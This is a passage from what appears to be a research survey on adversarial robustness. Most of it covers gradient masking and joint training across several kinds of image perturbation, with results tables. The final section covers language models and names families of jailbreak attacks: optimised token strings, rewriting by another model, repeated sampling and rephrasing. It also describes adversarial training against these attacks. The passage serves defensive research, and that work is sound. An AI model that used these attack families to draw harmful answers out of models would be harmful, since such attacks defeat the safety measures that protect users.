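Here s_y is the score of the correct class, the maximum is the highest score of any wrong class, and s_(1) and s_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.67% accuracy under the improved search with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% with a version of the new loss aimed at specific wrong classes.

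Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 of them, and more than 30 points below for eight. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks lost far less accuracy.

| Search | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | MNIST, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Previously reported accuracy | 47.04% | 89.62% |
| Improved PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
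| Improved PGD, new loss | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| Search for the smallest harmful change | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack (gradient-free) | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks, as one would expect if the gradients lead to harmful changes. On MNIST it was the strongest, so gradient searches missed some harmful changes there, but only on about 2% of the images.

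Later work has tried to improve on AutoAttack's fixed list of searches. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of searches. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues built combinations from a larger pool of gradient searches and tested them on 13 networks not used to select them, 12 of which had been trained on ℓ∞ changes. Even with 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the new combination left ℓ∞ accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did. Six years of further work on gradient searches had therefore uncovered almost no additional ℓ∞ failures in these networks.

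### Borrowing changes from fixed networks

Each PGD step adds computation to training. Ensemble adversarial training keeps the faster one-step search but prevents the network from weakening all of the input changes used in training. Tramèr and colleagues computed some changes on the network being trained and took others from separate networks with fixed weights, switching between these sources from batch to batch.

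Tests of the method used ImageNet and a budget of 16 brightness levels. The last column below gives the highest error from any of 20 attacks, all computed on networks not used in training.

| Inception v3 network | Error on unaltered images | Error under one-step changes from its own gradients | Highest error under borrowed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
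| One-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble training, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Ensemble training, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Ensemble training reduced the error under changes borrowed from another network from 40.8% to 34.0%. Adding a third fixed network lowered it by only another 0.6 points, so Tramèr and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to separating the search from the weights of the network being trained, and little to the variety of networks. The trained network's gradients also became less misleading, but iterated attacks that used them still caused about as much error as after one-step training.

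Tramèr and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simplified version that trains only on borrowed changes. It comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies what happens when test data come from a different source than the training data. Each fixed network supplies a distribution of altered images, A₁ to A_k, and the future attack supplies another, A*. With probability at least 1 − κ over the N training examples,

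$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|\hat R(h,\mathcal A_{\text{train}})-R(h,\mathcal A^*)\big|\le \operatorname{disc}_{\mathcal H}(\mathcal A_{\text{train}},\mathcal A^*)+2R_N(\mathcal H)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\kappa)}{N}}\right)$$

The left side is the largest gap, for any network h of the chosen type H, between its average loss on the training changes and its expected loss under the new attack. R_N(H) measures how flexible this type of network is, and like the last term it shrinks to zero as N grows. The remaining term, the discrepancy, does not:

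$$\operatorname{disc}_{\mathcal H}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_{\mathcal A_i}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)]-\Pr_{\mathcal A^*}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)]\Big|$$

For each training attack, the formula finds the pair of networks whose rate of agreement differs most between that attack and the new one, then averages these differences over the training attacks. Informally, Tramèr and colleagues require that the new attack not be "much stronger" on average than the training attacks. More precisely, the new attack should rank networks by robustness in roughly the same order as the training attacks do.

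An attack computed from the trained network's own weights can easily violate this condition, because its changes may badly harm that network while barely affecting others. The method can therefore fail against such attacks without contradicting the guarantee. The guarantee may also be too loose to be useful even for borrowed changes. If two networks of type H can agree on all the training changes and disagree on all the new ones, the discrepancy reaches its maximum of 1, and deep networks are probably flexible enough to come close to that.

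A 2017 competition gave the method a more practical test by having entrants attack one another's defences. The overall winner, which used a different technique, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The best worst-case score, 53.6%, came from a defence that randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained network. The organizers had chosen easy test images, so these scores are higher than they would be on ImageNet as a whole.

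### Threshold filters on MNIST

PGD training can produce gradient masking of its own, outside the norm used in training. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales each pixel on its own, and the network then subtracts a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Tramèr and Boneh worked out how this defeats gradient searches in other norms. One of the filters computes approximately

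$$z=\max\big(0,\;1.34\,(x-0.3)\big)$$

for a pixel value x between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

| Pixel value x | Filter output z | Slope of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.34 |

Most pixels in an MNIST image belong to the black background. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where the filter's output is still zero, and lower a white pixel only to 0.7, where the filter is still active. So for nearly all pixels, the filter never switches on or off during the attack. The loss stays smooth, and PGD can follow its gradient.

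An ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn four black pixels completely white, and an ℓ1 budget of 10 can turn ten. Each of these changes raises the filter's output from 0 to 0.94, which can change the network's answer. But the slope is zero at a black pixel and stays zero until the pixel passes 0.3, so the gradient carries only a faint signal, through the weak filters, about which pixels to change. A search that tries changes and observes only the predicted label does not need a slope, so the threshold does not stop it.

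Tramèr and Boneh's own ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 changes when they searched for those changes with PGD, but only 14.0% when they used a label-only search. Mądry and colleagues had used PGD when they reported that their network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. That apparent transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 was probably due in large part to PGD's failure to find the harmful changes.

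Thresholds alone do not make a network robust. Mądry and colleagues built the trained network's filters and other features into new networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD made the new networks misclassify every test image.

### Training on three norms with gradient searches

Tramèr and Boneh tested on MNIST whether training on ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes, in addition to ℓ∞ changes, removes the problem. They attacked each training image with gradient searches in all three norms and trained a network on the most harmful result. They compared this network with others that were each trained on a single norm.

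| Test attack | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, PGD | 91.1% | 0.4% | 71.7% |
| ℓ1, gradient search | 66.9% | 70.4% | 72.1% |
| ℓ1, label-only search | 15.0% | 89.7% | 69.6% |
| ℓ2, PGD | 78.1% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| ℓ2, label-only search | 14.0% | 81.7% | 59.7% |
| Union of all attacks | 6.8% | 0.4% | 52.4% |

The jointly trained network scored at least 70% under every gradient search, so it looked fairly robust in all three norms. Once the researchers added label-only searches, its union accuracy was 52.4%. A second version, trained on all three altered images instead of only the worst, had a union accuracy of 49.9%.

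Training on ℓ∞ perturbations leads the network to learn threshold filters. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 searches used in training then find weaker perturbations, so training on them leaves the network vulnerable in those norms. Using many search steps does not prevent this, because each step follows a misleading gradient.

Masking explains only part of the drop to 52.4%. The joint network scored 71.7% under ℓ∞ PGD alone, almost 20 points below the network trained only on ℓ∞ changes.

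Training does not always find a masked solution, even when one would lower the training loss. The ℓ2-trained network, for example, appears to be genuinely robust to ℓ2 attacks, because PGD was a stronger ℓ2 attack on it than the label-only search. Yet the ℓ∞-trained network, which has threshold filters, scored higher under ℓ2 PGD (78.1% compared with 74.7%), so the ℓ2-trained network could probably have reached a lower training loss by learning the same filters.

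### Degenerate solutions in multi-step training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argued that PGD training has the same flaw as one-step training. In their view, it makes the loss nearly flat around ordinary images, so a gradient search has little to follow. If the gradient at an image is zero, a small change r alters the loss by approximately

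$$L(\theta,x+r,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\approx \tfrac12\, r^{\top}H\,r$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a change of fixed length, the best direction is the one in which the loss curves upwards most. Finding this direction exactly would be expensive. Their "second-order" search approximates it by averaging the gradients at randomly displaced copies of the image, and then steps along the average.

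On an MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the new search reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 0.0% under ℓ2 changes of up to 4, but only from 92.5% to 91.3% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3.

The ℓ2 result does not show that training reached a degenerate minimum as Tramèr and colleagues define it, because in a degenerate minimum the training search misses large losses within its own set of changes. This network was trained on the ℓ∞ set, where the stronger search increased the failure rate by only 1.2 percentage points. The masking appeared in the ℓ2 set, which training never searched.

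A flat loss also explains the difference between the norms poorly, since it should hinder ℓ∞ searches too. Tramèr and Boneh made this objection to an earlier paper by the same researchers. Threshold filters can explain both results. They may also explain why the second-order search works so well, if the random displacement lifts some black pixels past 0.3 and so gives the loss a nonzero gradient at those pixels.

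The size of the ℓ2 budget accounts for some of the collapse in accuracy. Mądry and colleagues noted that changes of length 4 can make people misread the digits too. But Li and colleagues' search still reduced accuracy to 41.04% with a budget of 2.

Their experiment with mixed training supports the argument better. They alternated between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, so training did search the ℓ2 set. The resulting network scored 73.2% under ℓ2 PGD but 18.3% under the second-order ℓ2 search, a gap that a degenerate solution would produce. This result agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's for three norms.

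Mixed training can also fail without masking. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with TRADES, a method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs for clean and altered images. The resulting network kept 84.2% accuracy under the second-order ℓ2 search but only 15.3% under ordinary ℓ∞ PGD, so a standard gradient attack was enough to expose its weakness.

Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. They suggest that its images have too many values for training to reach even a degenerate minimum. A simpler possibility is that colour photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, and a threshold cannot protect these the way it protects black and white ones. Tramèr and Boneh's measurements also suggest that gradients are informative on CIFAR-10. Two gradient-based ℓ1 attacks reduced their ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 19.4% and 17.6%, while a label-only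 attack left it at 52.7%.

### Failures that remain with a strong search

Scionis and colleagues' tests let us directly compare changing the search with changing the norm. They measured the accuracy of one ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack and under their largest combination of searches.

| Allowed changes | AutoAttack | Larger combination of searches |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | 51.5% |
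| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| ℓ1, 12 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Replacing the search changed the result by less than one point in every norm, while switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 perturbations lowered it by 46 points. Stronger ℓ∞ robustness also came with little ℓ1 robustness. Scionis and colleagues tested twelve ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks. The best reached 67.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, but none scored above 16.5% under ℓ1 attack.

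Results varied more on ImageNet. With an ℓ1 budget of 40, five of ten ℓ∞-trained networks kept between 34% and 41% accuracy, while the other five kept less than 9%. The attack was the same for all ten, so the difference must come from the networks or how they were trained. ℓ∞ training therefore does not always transfer poorly to ℓ1.

A stronger training search removes most of the failure that gradient masking causes within a single norm. On CIFAR-10, a change of search that reduced an FGSM-trained network's accuracy to zero lowers a PGD-trained network's by only a few points. The large losses under ℓ1 attack remain, and on CIFAR-10 ordinary gradient searches find them easily, so they must come from the features, the coverage of training or the choice of budgets. In joint training on MNIST, however, masking survives, and more gradient steps would not remove it. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training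 on gradient-free attacks, or extending methods that mathematically prove robustness to cover several norms. They expect the first to require a lot of computation and the second to give much weaker guarantees than the robustness that adversarial training achieves in practice.

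## Does training on several attacks at once fix the transfer?

Training a network on several attacks at once protects it against that set much better than training on any one of them, but it usually resists each attack somewhat less well than a network trained on that attack alone. If networks failed against new attacks only because training covered too few, adding the missing attacks should fix the problem with little loss of resistance. The loss suggests that different attacks also require conflicting features, so that adding one attack to training weakens resistance to the others.

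### The max and avg rules

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two rules for joint training. Both run a separate search for each of n attacks on every training image, which gives n changes, δ₁ to δₙ. The "max" rule trains on the most harmful of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{k}\,L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y)\Big]$$

The "avg" rule trains on all of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(\theta,x+\delta_k,y)\Big]$$

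The max rule trains the network against an attacker who picks the most effective attack for each image, which is the situation union accuracy measures. The avg rule trains it for good average accuracy across the attacks. Under both rules, the computation needed to search for adversarial examples grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh applied both rules to CIFAR-10 with the same ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets as for their specialists.

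| Training | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.2% (ceiling) |
| Both attacks, avg rule | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both attacks, max rule | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If a single network matched each specialist on that specialist's own attack, the ceiling on its union accuracy would be the lower of the two specialists' scores. It could reach that ceiling only if every image it classified correctly under the ℓ1 attack was also classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.

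The max rule fell 5.1 points short of the ceiling, 3.7 from its lower ℓ1 accuracy and 1.4 from images it classified correctly only under the ℓ1 attack. Its union accuracy was still 8 points higher than that of the model trained only on ℓ1 attacks, which reached 53.1%. Results were similar for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. There the max rule reached 65.7% on CIFAR-10, against a ceiling of 71.0%, and 83.8% on MNIST, against 91.4%. Joint training on three norms did much worse on MNIST, partly because of gradient masking.

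This ceiling is only as reliable as the specialist networks used to calculate it. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, an ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network had 69.1% accuracy against ℓ1 PGD alone but 7.9% against PGD combined with other ℓ1 attacks. The formula would put the ceiling at 7.9%, yet a jointly trained network in the same paper reached 47.0% union accuracy.

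### Attacks that mix two kinds of change

Union accuracy measures robustness to attackers who make only one kind of change to each image. Tramèr and Boneh also studied affine attacks, which combine two kinds. The attacker chooses a fraction β between 0 and 1, then makes one change that uses β of the first budget and another that uses 1 − β of the second. For example, the attacker might rotate an image by up to 15 degrees and add ℓ∞ noise at half strength.

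For a linear classifier, mixing two ℓp changes gains the attacker nothing. Suppose the first kind alone can push the classifier's total in the wrong direction by at most A, and the second by at most B. A mixture can then push it by at most

$$\beta A+(1-\beta)B\;\le\;\max(A,B)$$

so the better of the two pure attacks is always at least as strong.

Rotations and shifts are an exception to this rule because their effect shrinks less than proportionally when their budget is cut. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, the attacker does most damage by swapping the strong feature x₀ with a weak feature whose value is especially misleading. The most misleading value lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean when there are 49 positions to choose from, and about 1.9 when there are 24. An attacker can therefore give up half the positions, keep most of the damage and use the other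 half of the budget for ℓ∞ noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing the two attacks is strictly stronger in this task for linear classifiers that give x₀ the largest weight.

They then attacked their max-trained networks with mixtures of two kinds of perturbation. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the search alternated between updating one perturbation and the other. For ℓ∞ and rotations, it tried random rotations and shifts, ran an ℓ∞ search on each rotated and shifted image, and kept the most damaging result.

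| Dataset and attacks | Accuracy under the union | Accuracy under mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Attacks that mixed ℓ∞ with ℓ1 perturbations lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points, which fits the common observation that trained networks are nearly linear close to the data. Attacks that mixed ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations lowered it by 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.2 on MNIST. Training had covered both attacks at full strength, but not their combinations.

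For non-linear classifiers, even mixtures of ℓp changes can defeat a rule that withstands each type alone. The non-linear rule that limits error in the artificial task to 35% works only if the attacker must choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. At the same budgets, no rule can do better than chance against mixtures of the two, because the attacker can give inputs from both classes the same distribution. For class +1, the attacker lowers all the weak features by the full ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η, so that their average falls from η to −0.5η. For class −1, the attacker uses two thirds of the ℓ1 budget of 3 to reverse x₀ and one third of the ℓ∞ budget to raise the average of the weak features from −η to −0.5η.

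### One search over several norms

The max and avg rules search each norm separately, so no search can build on what another has found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* replaces the separate searches with one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). From the current change δᵗ, it computes a candidate step for each norm p:

$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^t+v_p(\delta^t)\big)$$

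As in PGD, v_p is the steepest step for norm p, and Π_p projects the result back into that norm's allowed set. The search keeps the candidate with the highest loss and repeats. The perturbation can therefore start as faint noise over the whole image and end as a large change to a few values. But every candidate lies inside one of the norm balls, so MSD does not train on affine mixtures that lie outside all of them.

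The paper compares MSD with the two older methods, the avg and max rules, under the usual CIFAR-10 budgets for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. Union accuracy was 47.0% with MSD, 40.6% with the avg rule and 34.9% with the max rule. On MNIST, MSD was again highest at 58.4%, but the max rule (42.1%) beat the avg rule (34.9%). The max rule was hard to tune on MNIST, where only 10% of the settings tried gave more than 40% union accuracy. MSD gave more than 50% in about 40% of runs.

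All three methods train networks to resist the same changes, so these differences suggest that training often settles on a poor solution. On MNIST, much of the problem was gradient masking, since nearly all the networks exceeded 50% accuracy when the researchers used only gradient attacks.

MSD's advantage over the max rule may not be general, though. The MSD paper also reports a union accuracy of 63.2% for a wide CIFAR-10 network trained in Tramèr and Boneh's setting, against their 61.1%. But Tramèr and Boneh restarted their gradient searches 20 times per image, while the MSD network was tested without repeated restarts. In the MSD paper's own experiments, up to ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, more than enough to erase the 2.1-point lead.

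### Brief fine-tuning of a robust network

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, compared the methods using the same set of test attacks. They trained some networks from scratch and fine-tuned others by training an ℓ∞-trained network for only three more epochs. Times are for one epoch of fine-tuning.

| Training rule | Union, three epochs of fine-tuning | Union, training from scratch | Seconds per epoch |
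|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 7.7% (no fine-tuning) | 6.3% | 151 |
| One norm at random per batch | 41.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| Avg | 40.6% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 42.2% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 42.6% | 43.9% | 306 |
| Extreme norms | 42.2% | 42.4% | 160 |

Here the max rule did as well as MSD, so its poor result in the earlier comparison probably came from the training set-up used there. Union figures are also hard to compare across papers. *Generalist++*, for example, uses "union" for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy.

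Three epochs were enough to raise union accuracy from 7.7% to about 42%. With Croce and Hein's method, in the last row, ℓ1 accuracy rose from 7.7% to 48.7% and ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. The coverage explanation predicts this combination of a large gain and a small loss.

Their method trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes, using one norm per batch and choosing more often the norm the network currently resists less well. It leaves out ℓ2 because a linear classifier that resists two sets of changes also resists every mixture of them, which is also why ℓp mixtures are no stronger against linear classifiers. With the usual ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets, a linear classifier that resists both is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 changes up to a size of about 0.6, which is above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Without counting the mixtures, the guarantee would reach only about 0.22.

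The argument held up well in tests, even though deep networks are not linear. The network fine-tuned without any ℓ2 changes scored 68.1% under ℓ2 attack, compared with 67.0% for the one trained on them with the max rule. Croce and Hein also varied the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets while keeping their product fixed. This keeps the ℓ2 radius covered by mixtures nearly constant but changes the radius covered by the two sets alone from 0.13 to 0.44. Resistance to ℓ2 changes stayed about the same.

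Fine-tuning also works on large networks, where joint training from scratch would take a lot of compute. One epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 5.3 points and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 4.8 points.

The drawback was greater for the most robust CIFAR-10 network tested. The table shows how the network changed after three epochs of training on ℓ1 perturbations alone or on both extreme norms.

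| Network | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on ℓ∞ | 65.6% | 8.1% |
| Fine-tuned on ℓ1 | 33.9% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuned on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 54.3% | 58.3% |

Training on ℓ1 alone removed nearly half of the network's ℓ∞ accuracy. Training on both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes saved about 20 points of it, so a large part of the loss was avoidable forgetting. The jointly trained network was still more than 11 points below the better figure for each norm. Longer training might narrow these gaps, since Croce and Hein found that union accuracy kept improving with more epochs.

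### Choosing among 21 attacks

Running every attack on every batch becomes impractical as the number of attacks grows. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 21 attacks (one for each of the three norms, a perceptual attack and 17 semantic attacks) but used only one per batch. They treated choosing the attack as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of that pick.

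The algorithm scores each attack on how fast the loss under that attack has been falling and on whether losses under the other attacks fell or rose during training with it. An attack that reduces robustness to the others therefore gets a lower score. A bonus for rarely used attacks keeps the estimates up to date.

The table gives average robust accuracy, in which the three norm-bounded attacks together count as much as the other 18 attacks combined. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, the average gives the extra weight to snow, blur and fog instead. PCGrad computes a gradient for every attack, then removes the parts that would move the model's weights in opposing directions. Times are averages over the three datasets.

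| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.5% | 16.6% | 40.2% | – |
| One attack at random | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 2,387 s |
| Bandit | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 2,408 s |
| Avg | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% | 47,241 s |
| PCGrad | 52.1% | 28.1% | 57.6% | 47,824 s |

Using one attack per batch made training about 20 times faster than the avg rule, with no loss of average accuracy. Most of this benefit came from sampling itself. On CIFAR-10, the bandit beat random choice by only 0.4 points, about the same as the standard deviation across five runs, but on SVHN it won by nearly two points.

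PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of the weight updates from different attacks, beat the avg rule by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN. If conflicting updates were the main obstacle to joint robustness, removing them should have helped more. The result does not rule out a conflict between features, because changing the updates cannot help if the network needs features that do not exist.

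Other experiments in the paper show a mild trade-off. As Wang and colleagues added groups of semantic attacks to CIFAR-10 training, average robustness over all attacks kept rising, but robustness to the three norm attacks declined slightly and steadily. Increasing the weight on each norm attack from 1 to 12 raised average accuracy under those attacks from 50.4% to 53.2% but lowered it under the other attacks from 53.0% to 49.2%. The paper reports averages rather than union accuracy, so an attack that still defeats the network could go unnoticed.

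### Routing between expert networks

If one set of weights must compromise between norms, a network with several sets might not have to. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built a mixture of experts, a network in which some layers have several versions and a small component called the router selects one for each input.

An ℓ1-trained and an ℓ∞-trained network of the same design can be joined by a curve between their weights. Training bends the curve so that the networks along it resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, though those near each end still do better against the attack type used to train that end. Zhang and Wang pick four networks from the curve, one each for unaltered images, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They copy only the three most sensitive layers from each network as experts and share the remaining layers.

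On ImageNet-100, the new network's union accuracy was 39.65%, compared with 37.52% for an earlier method that uses a single network from such a curve and 35.84% for MSD. On CIFAR-100, the three scores were 18.23%, 15.86% and 15.21%. The new network was also more accurate under each separate norm. Some of the improvement may come from its extra weights rather than from specialization, since using experts in five layers raised the ImageNet-100 score to 42.93%. Seven layers gave no further gain, and on CIFAR-100 they took 35.5 hours to train, compared with 14.6 for three.

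Routing gives the attacker a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an ℓ∞ attack that steers an image to the ℓ1 expert and makes that expert fail. They defend against it by rejecting any network on the curve whose worst accuracy over the three norms is too far below the best available.

| Allowed shortfall, ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the routing attack |
|---|---|---|
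| 2 points | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| 5 points | 42.9% | 31.8% |
| 10 points | 47.5% | 15.7% |

Looser selection improved the standard score but made the network much weaker against the routing attack. AutoAttack missed harmful changes of a kind it was supposed to find, so the routing had made the network look more robust than it was.

Even the strictest setting scored 14.6% on CIFAR-100 under the routing attack. If that attack used the standard ℓ∞ budget and the figure describes the whole network's predictions, true union accuracy is at most 14.6%, which is below both competing methods. On ImageNet-100, the same reasoning limits union accuracy to 38.2%, a lead of less than one point.

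### Attacks left out of training

Croce and Hein tested whether joint training on the three norms also helps against eight other attacks. One changes a limited number of pixels, one changes a patch, and one changes the frame of the image. The other five are fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic deformation and JPEG. The table shows results for four of the attacks, then the average and union over all eight. The perceptually trained network, from Laidlaw and colleagues, has a different design.

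| Trained on | Few pixels | Fog | Snow | JPEG | Average of eight | Union of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 0.1% | 47.3% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 7.3% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| ℓ2 | 13.2% | 44.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| ℓ1 | 40.9% | 35.6% | 20.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Perceptual changes | 23.3% | 53.5% | 25.6% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
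| Three norms, max rule | 35.1% | 34.5% | 35.0% | 33.5% | 39.7% | 15.3% |
| Extreme norms | 39.5% | 34.8% | 33.4% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

The best single-norm network had a union accuracy of 8.6%, and joint training raised this to 15.9%. It mostly combined strengths that the single-norm networks had separately. Training on the extreme norms gave nearly as much resistance to few-pixel attacks as ℓ1 training did, and nearly as much resistance to snow as ℓ∞ training did. It did better against JPEG than training on any single norm.

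Fog is the exception. Both jointly trained networks were less accurate on it than the ordinary network, but their accuracy on unaltered images was also about 15 points lower, which is enough to explain the difference. Even the best network failed on 84% of images when the attacker could choose among the eight attacks, so training on three norms does not remove most of the vulnerability to other kinds of change.

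Wang and colleagues found that adding more attacks to training can also weaken a model's resistance to an attack it has not yet trained on. When they added edge, fog and texture attacks, robustness on CIFAR-10 fell slightly against the prison, whirlpool and polka-dot attacks, which training had not yet included.

### Conflict or optimisation difficulty

Comparing each method with the union ceiling shows roughly how much of the loss comes from the training rule. Croce and Hein's specialists, trained from scratch, set the ceiling at 48.1%. The avg rule reached 40.1% and the max rule 44.0%, so switching from avg to max recovered about half of the eight-point shortfall. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, the ℓ∞ specialist scored 50.7%. The max rule fell 15.8 points short of that score, and MSD fell only 3.7 points short.

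The part of the loss that varies with the training method looks like optimisation difficulty, because the data, network design and test attacks stayed the same. This part makes up between about half and three quarters of the loss. An unavoidable conflict could account for at most the remaining four points or so of lost union accuracy in these experiments.

Union accuracy doesn't show the full conflict, though, because it mostly reflects the norm against which the model is least robust. When Croce and Hein trained models from scratch, the one trained only on ℓ1 attacks reached 59.5% ℓ1 accuracy, while the jointly trained models reached between 48.6% and 54.0%. Except for the avg rule, joint methods with higher ℓ∞ accuracy had lower ℓ1 accuracy. Choosing a norm at random gave 40.7% for ℓ∞ and 54.0% for ℓ1, while the max rule gave 45.7% and 48.6%. Either conflicting features or too small a network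 could produce this pattern.

A third possibility is that robustness to several attacks at once generalizes less well to new images. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized more because they could not learn features that withstand both attacks. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between training and test performance for adversarial training in general. It proves a bound on this gap for ℓ2 changes that depends partly on correlations among the network's weights, and adds a training penalty that reduces those correlations.

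In at least one case, training fails to find a better solution that exists. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black areas at its edges. A network could answer as the rotation specialist would when it detects these areas, and as the ℓ∞ specialist would otherwise. Tramèr and Boneh point out that this would give the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%. The avg rule, which is meant to maximize that average, reached 73.0%.

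## Do the same explanations hold for language models?

Of the four explanations, narrow coverage applies best to language models. Training against one family of attacks often protects a model against several others, but prompts unlike any in its training can still elicit harmful answers. There is less evidence than in image classifiers that defending against one kind of attack conflicts with defending against another. The stronger conflict is between refusing forbidden requests and answering harmless ones.

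### What changes when the input is text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can add, remove or replace a token, but can't change one slightly, the way they could slightly change the brightness of a pixel in an image.

Adversarial training also has a different aim for language models. An image classifier should keep the same label when the image changes slightly. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim for a language model as output safety, meaning that the model should give no harmful answer to any prompt. The attack doesn't have to preserve the prompt's meaning, so the attacker can use any wording, and the possible attacks don't all lie within a small ball around an original prompt.

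Attacks fall into families according to what they vary:

- Optimised strings vary a run of tokens added to the request.
- Rewriting by another model varies the wording and framing of the whole request.
- Repeated sampling varies the spelling at random, or only the model's own random choices, over many attempts.
- Natural rephrasing varies ordinary properties of the request, such as its tense or language.

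Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A second language model generally judges the answers. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so researchers also test whether the model answers harmless requests. They often use XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming wording.

### Training on text, embeddings and activations

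The most direct method generates new attack prompts while the model trains. This is slow because searching over tokens takes far more computation than following a gradient. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) report in *MixAT* that R2D2, one such method that trains on optimised strings, takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters.

A cheaper method makes use of the model's first step, which turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. PGD can search there as it does in images. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the training problem as

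$$\min_\theta\left\{-\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]\right\}$$

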